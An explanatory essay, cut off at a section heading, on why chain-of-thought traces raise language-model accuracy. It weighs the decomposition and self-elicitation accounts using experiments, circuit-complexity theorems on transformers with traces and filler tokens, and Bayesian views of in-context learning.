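# Why chain-of-thought helps language models: breaking up the computation or prompting themselves

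## The two explanations and what each predicts

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. It reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and writes one token at a time. The network takes in the question and whatever it has already written, then computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software samples one token from those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Each run of the network is called a forward pass.

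In each forward pass, information from the question goes through a fixed number of layers once, so a model asked for the product of two eight-digit numbers gets no more layers before the next token than one asked for the capital of France. But the number of passes can vary. A model that writes two hundred tokens before its answer runs two hundred more passes than a model that answers at once, and each later pass can read the tokens that earlier passes produced.

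The text a model writes between the question and its final answer is its trace. Most of the literature calls it a chain of thought, though some authors prefer "intermediate tokens", which doesn't imply that the model is thinking. Reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, are language models trained, usually by reinforcement learning, to write a long trace before they answer. *(How) Do Reasoning Models Reason?* (Kambhampati, Stechly and Valmeekam, 2025) describes the core of this training for R1. The model writes several traces for a question with a checkable answer, a program scores each attempt by its final answer, and the training makes the successful attempts more probable. The score does not depend on what the trace says, so the training could favour any text that leads to right answers, whatever the reason it helps.

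Writing a trace often raises a model's accuracy, sometimes by a lot, but researchers disagree about why. On the decomposition account, a trace helps because it splits a computation into small steps and stores partial results that later steps use. On the self-elicitation account, a trace helps because the model's own writing serves as context that draws out knowledge or abilities the question alone did not. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI says the company's model reasons as a human would, while Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University compares a trace to words a person mumbles to jog their memory.

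### Where the method came from

Both ideas date back to 2021, and partly to the same paper. In *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, Reynolds and McDonell (2021) studied how the wording of a prompt changes the performance of GPT-3, then OpenAI's largest language model. They tested a version of GPT-3 called Curie on translation from French to English. With OpenAI's own prompt and no solved examples, it scored 18.7 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human reference translations. A prompt that only labelled the two lines "French:" and "English:" raised the score to 33.3, more than the 27.9 it reached with OpenAI's prompt and ten solved examples. Two labels could not have taught the model French, so it already had the ability to translate, and OpenAI's prompt alone had failed to bring it out. Often the model had continued the text in French instead of translating it.

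Reynolds and McDonell then proposed having the model write the useful prompt itself. A short opening such as "This problem asks us to", which they called a metaprompt, leads the model to restate the problem and set out a procedure for solving it. They also observed that a model that must answer in its first token has only a single pass to compute the answer, and that written text could serve as scratch space. They said it could be used for both step-by-step procedures and elaborations that bring up the right answer by association, so both explanations appear on the same page. One of their examples shows that a model can write down a correct intermediate result and then misuse it. Asked for f(f(3)) where f(x) = x·x, GPT-3 correctly wrote f(3) = 9 but then concluded 27 instead of 81.

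In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) attributed language models' failures at arithmetic and at predicting the output of programs at least partly to the fixed depth of the forward pass. They trained models to write intermediate steps in a "scratchpad" before answering. For 29 + 57, the scratchpad records 9 + 7 as a 6 with a carry of 1, then 2 + 5 + 1 as an 8, and then the answer, 86. When models of up to a billion parameters were trained on sums of up to eight digits, even the largest failed without the scratchpad, while those above a certain size succeeded with it. Their accuracy on nine- and ten-digit sums, which were not in the training data, also rose with model size. But a model has to learn to write a trace before the trace can help. On Python programs written by people, with only 374 training tasks, the scratchpad model got 5% right and the model that answered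 directly got 10%.

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) used prompting instead of training in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They put a few solved examples in the prompt (eight for most of the arithmetic tests), each with its steps written out, and the model imitated the format. This more than doubled the accuracy of the largest GPT and Google PaLM models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. It helped little or did harm on single-step problems. The gains appeared only in models of around 100 billion parameters. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical steps and did worse than they did without writing steps.

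In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) then dropped the examples as well. They added one sentence, "Let's think step by step", and the accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 rose from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, another set of word problems, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K. The model first wrote its reasoning, and the software then pasted that reasoning into a second prompt that asked for the answer. They called the second prompt "self-augmented" because the model had written part of it.

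This result shows only that the added sentence elicits a trace, which nobody disputes. It doesn't show whether the trace then elicits the answer or computes it, so it doesn't settle the question in favor of self-elicitation, even though the added sentence contains nothing about any particular problem.

### The decomposition account

Nye and colleagues gave most of the reasoning behind this account. A model with a scratchpad can keep processing for as long as the problem requires. It can also write its intermediate state in the text and look it up later, so it doesn't have to hold everything in the network's internal values at once. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, similarly describes the scratchpad as a persistent working memory.

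Take 17 × 24. A model that answers directly has to begin with the leading digit of 408, or with the whole number if its vocabulary has a token for it. That leading digit is a 4 only because 340 and 68 together pass 400. One forward pass must therefore form both partial products, add them and catch the carry before anything appears on the page. With a trace, the work goes like this:

1. The model writes 24 = 20 + 4.
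2. It writes 17 × 20 = 340. The passes that produce 340 need only the 17 and the 20.
3. It writes 17 × 4 = 68. The 340 plays no part here and waits in the text.
4. It writes 340 + 68 = 408. These passes read the two stored numbers and add them. They have no multiplication left to do.

No single pass has to do the whole computation, and longer numbers require more lines of about the same difficulty. But errors accumulate. If each step has a 99% chance of being right, independently of the others, a trace of fifty steps has about a 61% chance of being entirely correct. Nye and colleagues thought that writing out the steps partly remedies this. Because each token is a discrete symbol, slight numerical noise inside the network does not pass from one step to the next, although a wrong symbol does.

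The account also predicts that if an experimenter changes the 68 to 78 and lets the model continue, the answer will become 418 specifically, not just get worse.

### The self-elicitation account

Kambhampati and his co-authors have put this account into a formula. Let T be the prompt that states a task, LLM(x) the text that the model produces when given x, and Sol(y, T) the condition that y contains a solution to T. For a given task there may exist a prompt augmentation PA, some additional string of tokens, such that

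P(Sol(LLM(T + PA), T)) > P(Sol(LLM(T), T))

In words, the model is more likely to solve the task with the additional tokens than without them. The difficulty is to find the right tokens, and so the model has to learn a function

PA = f(T, LLM)

which supplies a suitable augmentation for each task. The model itself is one of the two arguments of f, so an augmentation that works for one model need not work for another. A reasoning model, on this view, has learned to apply something like f to every question it receives.

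The formula does not require PA to make sense to a reader. Kambhampati and colleagues point to adversarial prompts, in which strings of gibberish reliably make models give answers that their developers had tried to prevent. They suggest that the trace may bring an unfamiliar problem closer to the kind of text the model saw in training. In their position paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, they call this idea "speculative" and recommend it as a direction for research. They argue more firmly that nobody should assume a trace means what it appears to mean.

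How could additional text raise accuracy without computing anything? Reynolds and McDonell supply the missing piece. A language model has learned from the writing of a great many people, and its probabilities after a prompt cover the ways in which any of them might have continued it. An invented example makes the arithmetic plain. Suppose that a bare question draws a careless style of answer 70% of the time and a careful style 30% of the time. Careless answers are right in 40% of cases and careful ones in 90%, and both styles give the answer straight away, in one pass. Overall accuracy is

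0.70 × 0.40 + 0.30 × 0.90 = 0.28 + 0.27 = 0.55

Now let the model first write an opening of the sort that careful authors write, after which the careful style is 95% likely:

0.05 × 0.40 + 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.02 + 0.855 = 0.875

Accuracy has risen from 55% to 87.5%. The opening contains no partial results and might be the same sentence for every question.

If c is the share of careful answers in this example, accuracy is 0.4 + 0.5c, which cannot exceed 90% however good the opening is. This kind of elicitation only changes how often the model uses each way of answering that it could already carry out in one pass, so it cannot make the model more accurate than the best of them. Stored partial results can, at least in principle, take a model from near zero to near-certain success on a problem that no style of direct answer would get right.

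### Why the formula cannot decide between them

The inequality only establishes that a trace helps, not how it helps, so it also holds in the wrong cases. Let T be "What is 17 × 24?" and let PA be "17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68". A model that sometimes fails on the bare question will presumably do better with these tokens in front of it, so PA fully meets the definition of a prompt augmentation. But PA is also a pure case of decomposition. The string "408", which is just the answer, satisfies the inequality better than anything else.

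The same difficulty affects *CoT is Not True Reasoning* (2025), which explains the benefit of a trace by the fact that each written step joins the context on which the next step and the answer depend. This is true, but a stored partial product works in exactly that way. (The paper's further claim, that the steps follow surface patterns in the training data and need not be a logical decomposition, does take a side.)

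In a given case, the trace decomposes the problem if the answer needs a value from the trace that one forward pass could not have computed from the bare question. The trace elicits if it prompts the model to do something it could already do in one pass, given a better context. To tell which is happening, an experimenter can look for a context that contains no values specific to the problem, such as a fixed phrase, and test whether direct answers after that phrase are as accurate as answers after a trace.

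The results from Kojima and colleagues allow a rough version of this. They ran their comparisons with two different cues for the final answer, one fitted to the format of each test and one that always read "The answer is". On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, changing the cue helped text-davinci-002 about as much as adding a trace did. Without a trace, the model got 12.7% with the fitted cue and 54.3% with the other. With a trace and the fitted cue, it got 54.8%. Since guessing at random would get about half of these questions right, both changes probably did little more than get the model to answer yes or no.

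On MultiArith, by contrast, changing the cue raised the accuracy of direct answers only from 17.7% to 22.7%, and adding eight solved examples without steps raised it to 33.8%. With a trace and no examples, the model reached 78.7%. Neither change came close to the trace, as the decomposition account would predict. This evidence is weaker than it looks, though. Failing to find a good enough phrase is less conclusive than finding one, because someone might still find one later.

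Some traces are hard to classify. In one example from Wei and colleagues, the question is whether a pear would sink in water. The trace gives a pear's density as about 0.6 g/cm³, which is less than water's, so the pear would float. Recalling the density looks like elicitation, and comparing it with another number looks like decomposition. The label depends on whether the model could have reached the answer in one pass if the prompt had been worded differently. It also depends on the model. A small model may be unable to find 17 × 24 without first writing down 17 × 20 = 340, while a large one may be able to compute the product in one pass and use the same written steps, if it uses them at all, for some other purpose.

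The link between good traces and right answers also does little to distinguish the two explanations. Wei and colleagues read 50 traces that had led LaMDA, another Google model, to right answers, and found that the steps were sound in 48 of them. The decomposition account predicts this, but so does the self-elicitation account, because a context that makes a careful answer likely also makes careful steps likely.

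### A third possibility

Both accounts assume that the content of the trace matters, which may be false or only sometimes true. Each extra token gives the network another pass and another set of internal values that later passes can read, and a model might use these for computation that doesn't appear in the text. Content-independent computation is the benefit a model gets from processing extra tokens, whatever those tokens say. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) calls it a "computational buffer" and reports that it accounts for part of the benefit of a trace on factual questions.

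The natural way to look for it is to replace the trace with filler tokens, such as dots or a repeated phrase. Filler tokens are more limited than written results. When the model writes a partial product, that result enters the next pass at the first layer, so the model can use the network's full depth to build on it. A row of dots is the same for every question, so it adds no new information at the first layer, and the extra passes can only work in parallel within the same number of layers. Circuit complexity, a branch of theoretical computer science, makes this limit exact.

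Wei and colleagues tried to separate all three possibilities in 2022. When they prompted the models to write only dots, as many as there were characters in the equation for the problem, accuracy was about the same as with no trace, which was evidence against extra computation as the explanation. When they prompted for only an equation, the models gained little on GSM8K but did improve on problems of one or two steps, where the equation follows easily from the wording. They concluded that on harder problems the model needs the intermediate sentences to arrive at an equation.

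In Wei and colleagues' remaining variant, the solved examples gave the reasoning after the answer, so the model did too. Accuracy again stayed near the baseline. They took this as evidence that a trace does more than activate knowledge. The result is good evidence that seeing worked reasoning in the prompt is not enough, but rather weak evidence about self-elicitation. A trace that comes after the answer is not yet in the context when the model produces the answer, so it cannot elicit anything, and the self-elicitation account predicts the same failure as the decomposition account.

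### Four tests

Better tests change the chain of thought itself or use questions where one of the two explanations can't apply, though each test has a weakness.

An experimenter can corrupt a trace by changing a value, such as the 68 in the multiplication 17 × 24. If the answer changes to match, the model used the value, but it may not have needed it. A model that can get 408 without the trace might still add up the numbers in front of it. If the answer stays correct, the model may have ignored the trace, or it may have redone the step correctly. The timing of the corruption also matters. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained small models on traces that belonged to other problems and found accuracy largely comparable to that of models trained on correct ones. Those models could learn to use irrelevant text during training, while a model whose normal trace is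 altered after training has had no such chance.

Replacing the reasoning with filler has its own problem. A phrase like "Let me think", or the mere presence of a trace, may put a reasoning model into a mode where it answers better, which would be a very simple form of elicitation. Gekhman and colleagues therefore compared a single short phrase with many repetitions of it, so that only the number of tokens differed.

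If a trace from one model fails to help another, that is evidence against decomposition, provided that the second model can do the remaining steps. This is because 340 is the right partial product for any model, whereas f(T, LLM) is fitted to one. A trace that does transfer is compatible with either explanation, because models trained on much the same text may respond to the same openings. Even gibberish can transfer. The title of one paper on adversarial strings, cited by Kambhampati and colleagues, describes its attacks as "transferable".

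Questions that can't be worked out from partial results, such as a person's date of birth, are perhaps the clearest test. If a chain of thought helps on these, the benefit must come from something other than breaking up the computation. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) attributes it mainly to better access to facts the model had already encoded, which is almost pure self-elicitation. However, a question that looks like a single step to a person may take the network several steps.

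| Test | Decomposition | Self-elicitation | Content-independent computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupt the trace (change 68 to 78) | The answer follows the error (418) or fails, unless the model redoes the step | Little change, as long as the topic and manner of the text survive | No change |
| Replace the trace with filler of equal length | The benefit disappears | The benefit disappears, apart from anything the filler phrase itself sets off | The benefit stays |
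| Move the trace to another model | The benefit carries over to any model that can do the remaining steps | The benefit shrinks, and more so the less the two models have in common | The benefit depends on length; the borrowed trace does no better than dots |
| Write a trace for a question with no steps | No benefit | A benefit where the model holds the answer and the bare question fails to draw it out | A benefit is possible, and any text of that length brings it |

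## What mathematical proofs show about written steps

The decomposition account depends on the claim that some computations do not fit into one forward pass. Researchers can prove this, given certain assumptions, because transformers, the networks behind nearly all language models, have a regular structure. In each layer, every position in the text collects information from earlier positions through an operation called attention, and a small network then processes each position separately.

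A transformer processes all positions in a layer at the same time, so it can do a lot of work in parallel. It can do much less work in sequence, because an operation that needs another's result has to come later in the network, and the number of layers is fixed.

### Circuits and four classes of problems

Complexity theorists study this limit with Boolean circuits, which are networks of gates that take in bits and put out one bit. An AND gate, for example, outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1. A circuit's size is its number of gates. Its depth is the longest path from an input to the output, which is roughly the time it takes if every gate works as soon as its inputs are ready. Theorists ask how size and depth must grow with n, the length of the input. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, use classes of problems defined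 in this way:

- AC0 contains the problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve with a number of gates that grows no faster than some power of n. The gates are AND, OR and NOT, and an AND or OR gate may take any number of inputs.
- TC0 adds majority gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1. With these, a circuit can count.
- NC1 lets the depth grow with the logarithm of n, but each gate takes at most two inputs. The logarithm (to base 2) is about 10 for an input of a thousand bits and about 20 for a million.
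- P contains the problems that an ordinary step-by-step program can solve in a time that grows no faster than some power of n.

Each class contains the one before it. AC0 is provably smaller than TC0, because no AC0 circuit can decide parity (whether a string of bits has an odd number of 1s), but a TC0 circuit can. Nobody has proved that TC0 is smaller than NC1, or even smaller than P. Li and colleagues describe this assumption as widely believed, and many of the theorems about traces depend on it.

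Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, start from their earlier result that a transformer that answers in one pass can only solve problems in TC0. The result assumes that the transformer stores its internal numbers with about log n bits of precision. Each layer multiplies numbers and adds them up over many positions, which a threshold circuit of fixed depth can also do. Stacking a fixed number of layers still gives a circuit of fixed depth. The bound holds for any setting of the network's weights, so training cannot get around it.

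Li and colleagues proved a tighter bound for more realistic arithmetic. If the precision stays constant as the input grows, and the hardware rounds after every addition, a single pass can compute only functions in AC0. Such a model fails at parity once the string is long enough. According to the overview *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results about transformers without chain-of-thought place them within TC0.

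### Five objects on a shelf

Composing permutations is the standard example of a problem that seems to need more than one pass. Suppose five different objects are on a shelf, in places numbered 1 to 5. An instruction rearranges them by listing which place each new object comes from. For example, 1 2 4 5 3 leaves the first two objects where they are, then moves the object in the fourth place to the third, the one in the fifth to the fourth, and the one in the third to the fifth. The problem is to determine whether a given list of such instructions, followed in sequence, returns the objects to their original order.

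With a trace, the model writes the new arrangement after each instruction:

| Instruction | Arrangement afterwards |
|---|---|
| (start) | 1 2 3 4 5 |
| 2 3 1 4 5 | 2 3 1 4 5 |
| 1 2 4 5 3 | 2 3 4 5 1 |
| 2 1 3 5 4 | 3 2 4 1 5 |
| 4 2 1 3 5 | 1 2 3 4 5 |

The answer is yes. Each line can be worked out from just the line above it and one instruction, and this takes five lookups however long the list is. The order of the instructions matters. Swapping the second and third would leave the shelf as 4 2 3 5 1.

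A model that answers at once can't just count how often each instruction occurs, but it can merge neighboring instructions in parallel while keeping their order. In the first round, it merges the first instruction with the second and the third with the fourth. In the next, it merges the two results. Four instructions take two rounds, and a thousand take ten. The number of rounds grows with the length of the list, but the model's number of layers is fixed. David Barrington proved in 1986 that this problem is as hard as any in NC1, so if TC0 is smaller than NC1, no transformer of fixed depth can solve it in one pass for lists of every length.

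Li and colleagues proved that for any circuit with T gates, a transformer of fixed depth and constant precision can compute the same answer in about T written steps. Their proof constructs the transformer. Information attached to each position in the text specifies which gate comes next and where its two inputs are. The model uses attention to fetch those inputs from the question or the steps already written, then computes the gate's output and writes it down. Each written bit enters the next pass at the first layer, so a network with L layers that writes T tokens before its answer can perform up to about L × (T + 1) dependent layers of computation, instead of L.

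They also trained small transformers on permutations. Without a trace, accuracy was usually about 20%, the same as guessing a number from 1 to 5. To test whether traces help only by giving the model more information during training, they trained other models to predict the same intermediate arrangements at earlier positions, without reading them back as input. These models did not solve the task well, and only those that wrote the arrangements and then read them did. That is good evidence for decomposition, at least in models trained for this one task. On addition modulo 7, where order doesn't matter and parallel counting is enough, shallow models with the extra training targets did well on inputs of moderate length even without a trace.

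### How many steps are enough

A few written steps add very little to what a transformer can compute. Suppose each step is a single bit and the model writes ten. A circuit can check all 1,024 possible traces in parallel and pick the one the model would have written. Li and colleagues used this argument to show that about log n steps, where n is the input length, leave a transformer within AC0 or TC0, depending on its precision.

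Merrill and Sabharwal studied what longer traces add by making a transformer imitate a Turing machine, the textbook model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. The transformer writes one token for each step of the machine and looks up the relevant earlier tokens to determine what is on the tape. They proved that a transformer with t(n) written steps can do anything that such a machine can do in about t(n) steps, and no more than a machine can do with memory of about t(n) + log n. The table below gives the consequences.

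| Written steps | For n = 1,000 | Problems within reach | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | At most TC0 | Parity |
| About log n | 10 | At most those that need memory of about log n | No known problem where these steps help |
| About n | 1,000 | All regular languages, which a machine with a fixed number of states can recognise | The shelf, which has 120 possible arrangements |
| About n² | 1,000,000 | Some graph problems that one pass cannot solve | Whether a chain of one-way roads leads from A to B |
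| Any fixed power of n | Varies | Exactly P | Whether a set of rules of the form "if A and B, then C" is consistent |

The positive results assume slight changes to the standard transformer, including attention restricted to the highest-scoring positions and a more flexible way of rescaling internal values. Merrill and Sabharwal also point out that some problems in P would require more passes than a large model could practically run.

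In *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) studied tasks more familiar to language model users than regular languages and rule sets, namely evaluating arithmetic expressions with brackets and solving systems of linear equations. They did the arithmetic modulo a prime so that each number fits in a single token. They proved that if TC0 and NC1 differ, then for any fixed depth and any width that grows polynomially with input length, some inputs are too long for a transformer to answer directly. If the transformer writes out its steps, constant width is enough. Five layers can then handle arithmetic, by working out one operation per line and copying the rest, and four can handle equations, by eliminating one variable at a time. Feng and colleagues stress that answering directly is hard because little of the work can be done in parallel, not because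 there is too much of it.

They extended the result to dynamic programming, a method that solves a large problem by filling in a table of smaller ones. One example is edit distance, the minimum cost of turning one string into another by inserting, deleting and replacing letters. For two strings of 20 letters, the table has 21 × 21 = 441 entries, and each depends on at most three neighbouring entries and two letters. A transformer of constant size can write out such a table and read off the answer if the table does not grow too fast and each entry depends on a fixed number of earlier ones.

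When Feng and colleagues trained transformers on four tasks, three-layer models that wrote out their steps reached nearly perfect accuracy on all four, including equations whose steps ran to about 500 tokens. Models of up to five layers that answered directly mostly scored below 60%.

### What filler tokens can add

Filler tokens, such as a row of dots, also give a model more positions to compute in. But Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) proved in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* that they cannot replace the trace if TC0 is smaller than P. A transformer of fixed depth whose filler grows as some power of n can solve exactly the problems in TC0.

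Their proof shows that the extra positions let a model check many combinations in parallel. Suppose the question is whether any word occurs twice in a text of 100 words. There are 10,000 ordered pairs of positions, so with 10,000 filler tokens, each token can check one pair, all in the same layer. A later layer combines the results to determine whether any pair matched. In general, for a text of n words, n to the power k filler tokens are enough to give every combination of k positions its own token. But if one condition depends on the result of another, and that one on a third, the model needs another layer for each level of nesting, however many filler tokens it has.

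Because all the dots are known in advance, the software can process them together, which makes them faster than a trace. But on the shelf problem they only give the model more room to merge instructions within a round, without adding rounds.

A transformer can also get those rounds by running the same block of layers repeatedly. Merrill and Sabharwal also studied these looped transformers. With filler and about log n repetitions, a looped transformer can solve the shelf problem without writing any intermediate arrangement. On the usual assumptions, looped transformers remain weaker than models that write long traces, even with many more repetitions.

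Filler can still make transformers more powerful within these limits. In *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers*, London and Kanade (2025) assigned a separate filler token to each gate and each wire of a circuit, so that two transformer layers carry out one circuit layer. With constant precision, transformers can compute everything in AC0 if they have filler, but only part of it if they don't. The proof applies to models that may use different weights for each input length, and it needs no unproven assumption about complexity classes. With log n precision, transformers with filler reach TC0, but London and Kanade could not prove that the filler is necessary. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) found that the correspondence with AC0 and TC0 still holds when the type of attention and the width of the model change.

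Dots failed to help in the 2022 experiments by Wei and colleagues. Li and colleagues say their theory explains this failure, but it is only part of the explanation. Dots cannot supply serial depth, but London and Kanade's result means they can help on parallel tasks, so the theory does not predict that they will always fail. A model may need many times more dots than the question has tokens, and it needs special training to use them. London and Kanade's own small model learned parity with filler only when the training also supplied intermediate targets. So when a model fails with dots in place of its trace, the task may have been serial, or the model may never have learned to use dots.

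### Tasks that can only be learned in steps

A learner may be unable to find weights that solve a problem, even if such weights exist. A second group of theorems therefore concerns how intermediate steps affect learning. In *Chain-of-Thought Provably Enables Learning the (Otherwise) Unlearnable*, Yang, Li and Wipf (2025) study learning from examples in the prompt. They cite *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* (2022), by Wies and colleagues, as earlier work on the same idea of dividing a task.

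Their main example is parity over a hidden set of bits. Imagine n switches and a lamp that is on when an odd number of certain switches are on. The learner sees many settings of the switches, and whether the lamp was on, but isn't told which switches matter. Yang and colleagues consider a learner that computes K fixed features of the input and fits a weight to each, with a limit B on the overall size of the weights. They proved that on the worst choice of switches

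error ≥ 1/2 − B × √(K / 2ⁿ)

The number of examples does not appear in this formula, so more examples cannot push the error below the bound. With K = 10,000 features, B = 10 and n = 40 switches, the error is at least 0.499. There are 2ⁿ possible sets of switches, and the corresponding functions are uncorrelated, so no fixed list of features can approximate all of them well.

If each example includes one intermediate step that keeps the values of the relevant switches and sets all the others to a neutral value, the same kind of learner can manage both stages of the task. It first learns which switches to keep, then learns the parity of whatever remains, which is the same function every time. If the intermediate step only copies the question, a lower bound can apply again, so the benefit for this learner depends on what the step contains.

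GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, showed the same pattern when Yang and colleagues gave it 100 examples in its prompt. With ten bits, four of them relevant, it got 54% right without the intermediate step and 94% with it. With eight relevant bits, it got 52% and 58%. This is limited evidence about traces because the added step nearly reveals which bits matter. Part of the gain must come from the information in the prompt, rather than from anything the model works out while writing.

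Yang and colleagues also proved that a task is about as hard to learn as its hardest step, as long as the number of steps stays fixed. To test this on GPT-4o, they built functions from simple operations on two integers and gave the model ten worked examples of each. When every operation had its own line, the model got 97% right on functions with one operation and 56% on functions with eight. When a function had only two operations but the examples merged them into one line, it got 35% right. The model therefore did better with eight separate operations than with two merged ones, though the fall from 97% to 56% shows that errors accumulate as steps are added.

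### A prompt as evidence about the document

None of these proofs explain why a given prompt makes a model write one kind of text rather than another. Feng and colleagues list this among their open questions, and theoretical work on self-elicitation starts from it.

In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021), Xie, Liang and colleagues treat a prompt as evidence about the kind of document it belongs to. Training documents stay coherent over long stretches, so to predict the next word well, a model has to infer some hidden property of the whole document, which they call a latent concept. When a prompt contains several solved examples, the model infers the concept that they share. In symbols, with c for the concept,

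P(answer | prompt) = Σ P(answer | c, prompt) × P(c | prompt)

where the sum runs over all concepts. A better prompt makes the right concept more probable, and the model need not learn any new skill. Xie and colleagues made a small artificial dataset with this structure, and both transformers and LSTMs, an older type of network, learned from examples in the prompt after training on it. The survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023) describes several later papers that developed the idea. One of them bounds the error by log(N)/τ for a mixture of N possible sources and a context of length τ, so a longer context narrows down the source.

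This gives the self-elicitation account a mechanism, but it also exposes a difficulty when the model writes the context itself. Take again the bare question with an overall accuracy of 55%, where out of 1,000 answers 700 are careless (40% right) and 300 are careful (90% right). Suppose 200 of the answers begin with a certain opening, and 190 of these are careful. After that opening, accuracy is 87.5%. But the other 800 answers include only 110 careful ones, so accuracy there is about 46.9%. The overall figure is

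0.2 × 0.875 + 0.8 × 0.469 = 0.55

which is exactly where it started. If a model samples its opening from the same distribution as everything else, and the opening contains no partial results, then good openings raise accuracy only as much as the others lower it. A Bayesian cannot learn anything, on average, from evidence that he or she made up.

Self-elicitation helps only if something makes the good openings more frequent. A user can do this by adding "Let's think step by step", and training can do it by rewarding the openings that lead to right answers. Good openings could also become more frequent because real models are not perfectly Bayesian. *AutoElicit* (2024) reports on work which found that language models violate the martingale property, which requires that a Bayesian's predictions do not drift, on average, as it conditions on samples drawn from those predictions. That evidence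 concerned data whose order carries no information, whereas order matters in reasoning traces, so it shows only that the Bayesian description is inexact.

*Unveiling the Statistical Foundations of Chain-of-Thought Prompting Methods* (2024) extends the Bayesian approach to prompts that contain worked examples. It assumes that a hidden variable governs how a multi-step solution unfolds, and proves that prompting a trained model with such examples is approximately equivalent to Bayesian estimation. The error is at most the sum of an error from imperfect training and an error from the prompt, and the prompting error shrinks exponentially with the number of examples. If each example is four times as probable under the right method as under a rival, five examples together are 4⁵, or 1,024, times as probable under the right method. However, a person writes these examples, so the theorem describes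 how a prompt gets a model to write out steps but doesn't establish how those steps then affect the answer.

### Choosing the steps and carrying them out

The prompt "Let's think step by step" does not specify what to write at each step. *Supervised Chain of Thought* (2024) therefore divides the model's problem into two parts. The model first has to choose a step template, a rule for what each step should record, and then follow it to an answer. The possible templates make up the prompt space, and the possible solutions under the chosen template make up the answer space. Methods that explore several lines of reasoning at once search the answer space, but the model still has to come up with the template itself.

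On the shelf problem, the right template is to write the whole arrangement after each instruction. A model could instead write how many objects each instruction moved. Every line might be correct, but none would record the arrangement that the next step needs. *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization* (2024) recommends that a person find the procedure that repeats throughout the computation and tell the model to follow it.

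*Why Prompt Design Matters and Works* (2025) measured the effect on GPT-4o mini, a smaller OpenAI model, with 1,000 instances per condition. On one basic reasoning task with inputs of length 20, the model got 57.9% right without a trace, 88.1% with an ordinary trace and 95.3% with a template written by a person. At length 35, it got 53.3%, 64.7% and 78.1%. The template therefore added about 7 points over an ordinary trace on the shorter inputs and 13 on the longer ones. With another template, labelled "SUB", accuracy stayed within about a point of 50% at every length. If the label stands for "suboptimal", as the paper's emphasis on correct supervision suggests, then a poorly chosen template can remove the whole benefit of writing out steps.

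In learning theory, *On the Cost and Benefit of Chain of Thought* (2026) makes a similar division, describing a trace as a series of questions and answers. A chain rule D produces each question from the original problem and everything written so far, and a function f computes the answer. For 7 × 26, D produces questions about single-digit products, a multiplication by 10 and an addition, so f only has to do these elementary operations.

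This split allows both accounts to be true of one trace. Suppose a model facing the shelf problem begins "I will write the arrangement after each instruction". This sentence contains no arrangement and could come before any list of instructions. It helps by making a useful way of continuing more likely, which is self-elicitation. The lines that follow store values that later lines need, which is decomposition. A single line can do both. For example, the arrangement 2 3 4 5 1 supplies the data for the next line and also makes another line of the same form more likely.

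Templates don't correspond exactly to elicitation, though. A model may recall a familiar template once prompted, but for an unfamiliar problem it may have to work out what to record, perhaps by trying several options and comparing them. That work is also computation and may need its own written steps. The measured gains from supplied templates don't separate these cases, because with a template from a person, the model doesn't have to recall a method or devise one.

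### From theorems to trained models

An upper limit such as TC0 applies to any trained model that meets the assumptions, because it holds for every setting of the weights. So if a model reliably solves shelf problems too long for a single pass, its trace must be supplying serial computation, because no style of direct answer could solve them. But the positive theorems only guarantee that suitable weights exist. Li and colleagues' construction stores the circuit in the information attached to each position, and it may use a different program for every input length. The proof gives no reason to expect that training on human text would lead to the same arrangement. Yang and colleagues likewise say it remains unclear, case by case, whether real language models will succeed, because that also depends on the data and the training process.

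The upper limits also concern inputs that grow without end, whereas most questions are short. Feng and colleagues point out that a transformer of fixed depth could solve their tasks directly if it were wide enough. They prove that the required width grows faster than any power of the input length, but they don't give a length at which an existing model must fail. On the shelf problem, twenty rounds of merging in pairs would handle about a million instructions. If a network could carry out each round in a few layers, the list would have to be very long before the network needed written steps to get around its limited depth.

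Multiplying two numbers of any length is in TC0, so with enough filler tokens, a transformer of fixed depth could compute the product without writing any partial results. The depth theorems therefore do not show that a model needs a trace to multiply 17 × 24, or even two eight-digit numbers. A model that fails without a trace may be too narrow, may not have learned the right circuit, or may have the circuit but not use it when given only the question. A trace could help in all three cases, but only in the last would it work through self-elicitation.

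## Small models trained on controlled traces

The theorems describe what a transformer could do with a trace, but not what it learns to do. To find out, researchers train small models on traces whose content they control. They choose a task with a known procedure, so that a program can write the traces, and then train otherwise identical models on correct traces, altered traces or answers alone. Differences in accuracy are then probably due to the change in training data. For example, the design of *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) includes 361 versions of one model, which differ in the kind of error in their training data, where the error enters the trace, how many examples contain it, and whether it affects the trace, the answer or both.

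Many of these models start from random weights and are trained only on the experimenter's data, so their behaviour is easier to explain than a commercial model's. Self-elicitation can also have little effect in them, because a model trained on only one kind of document has few other ways of answering to draw out.

### Facts that never appear together

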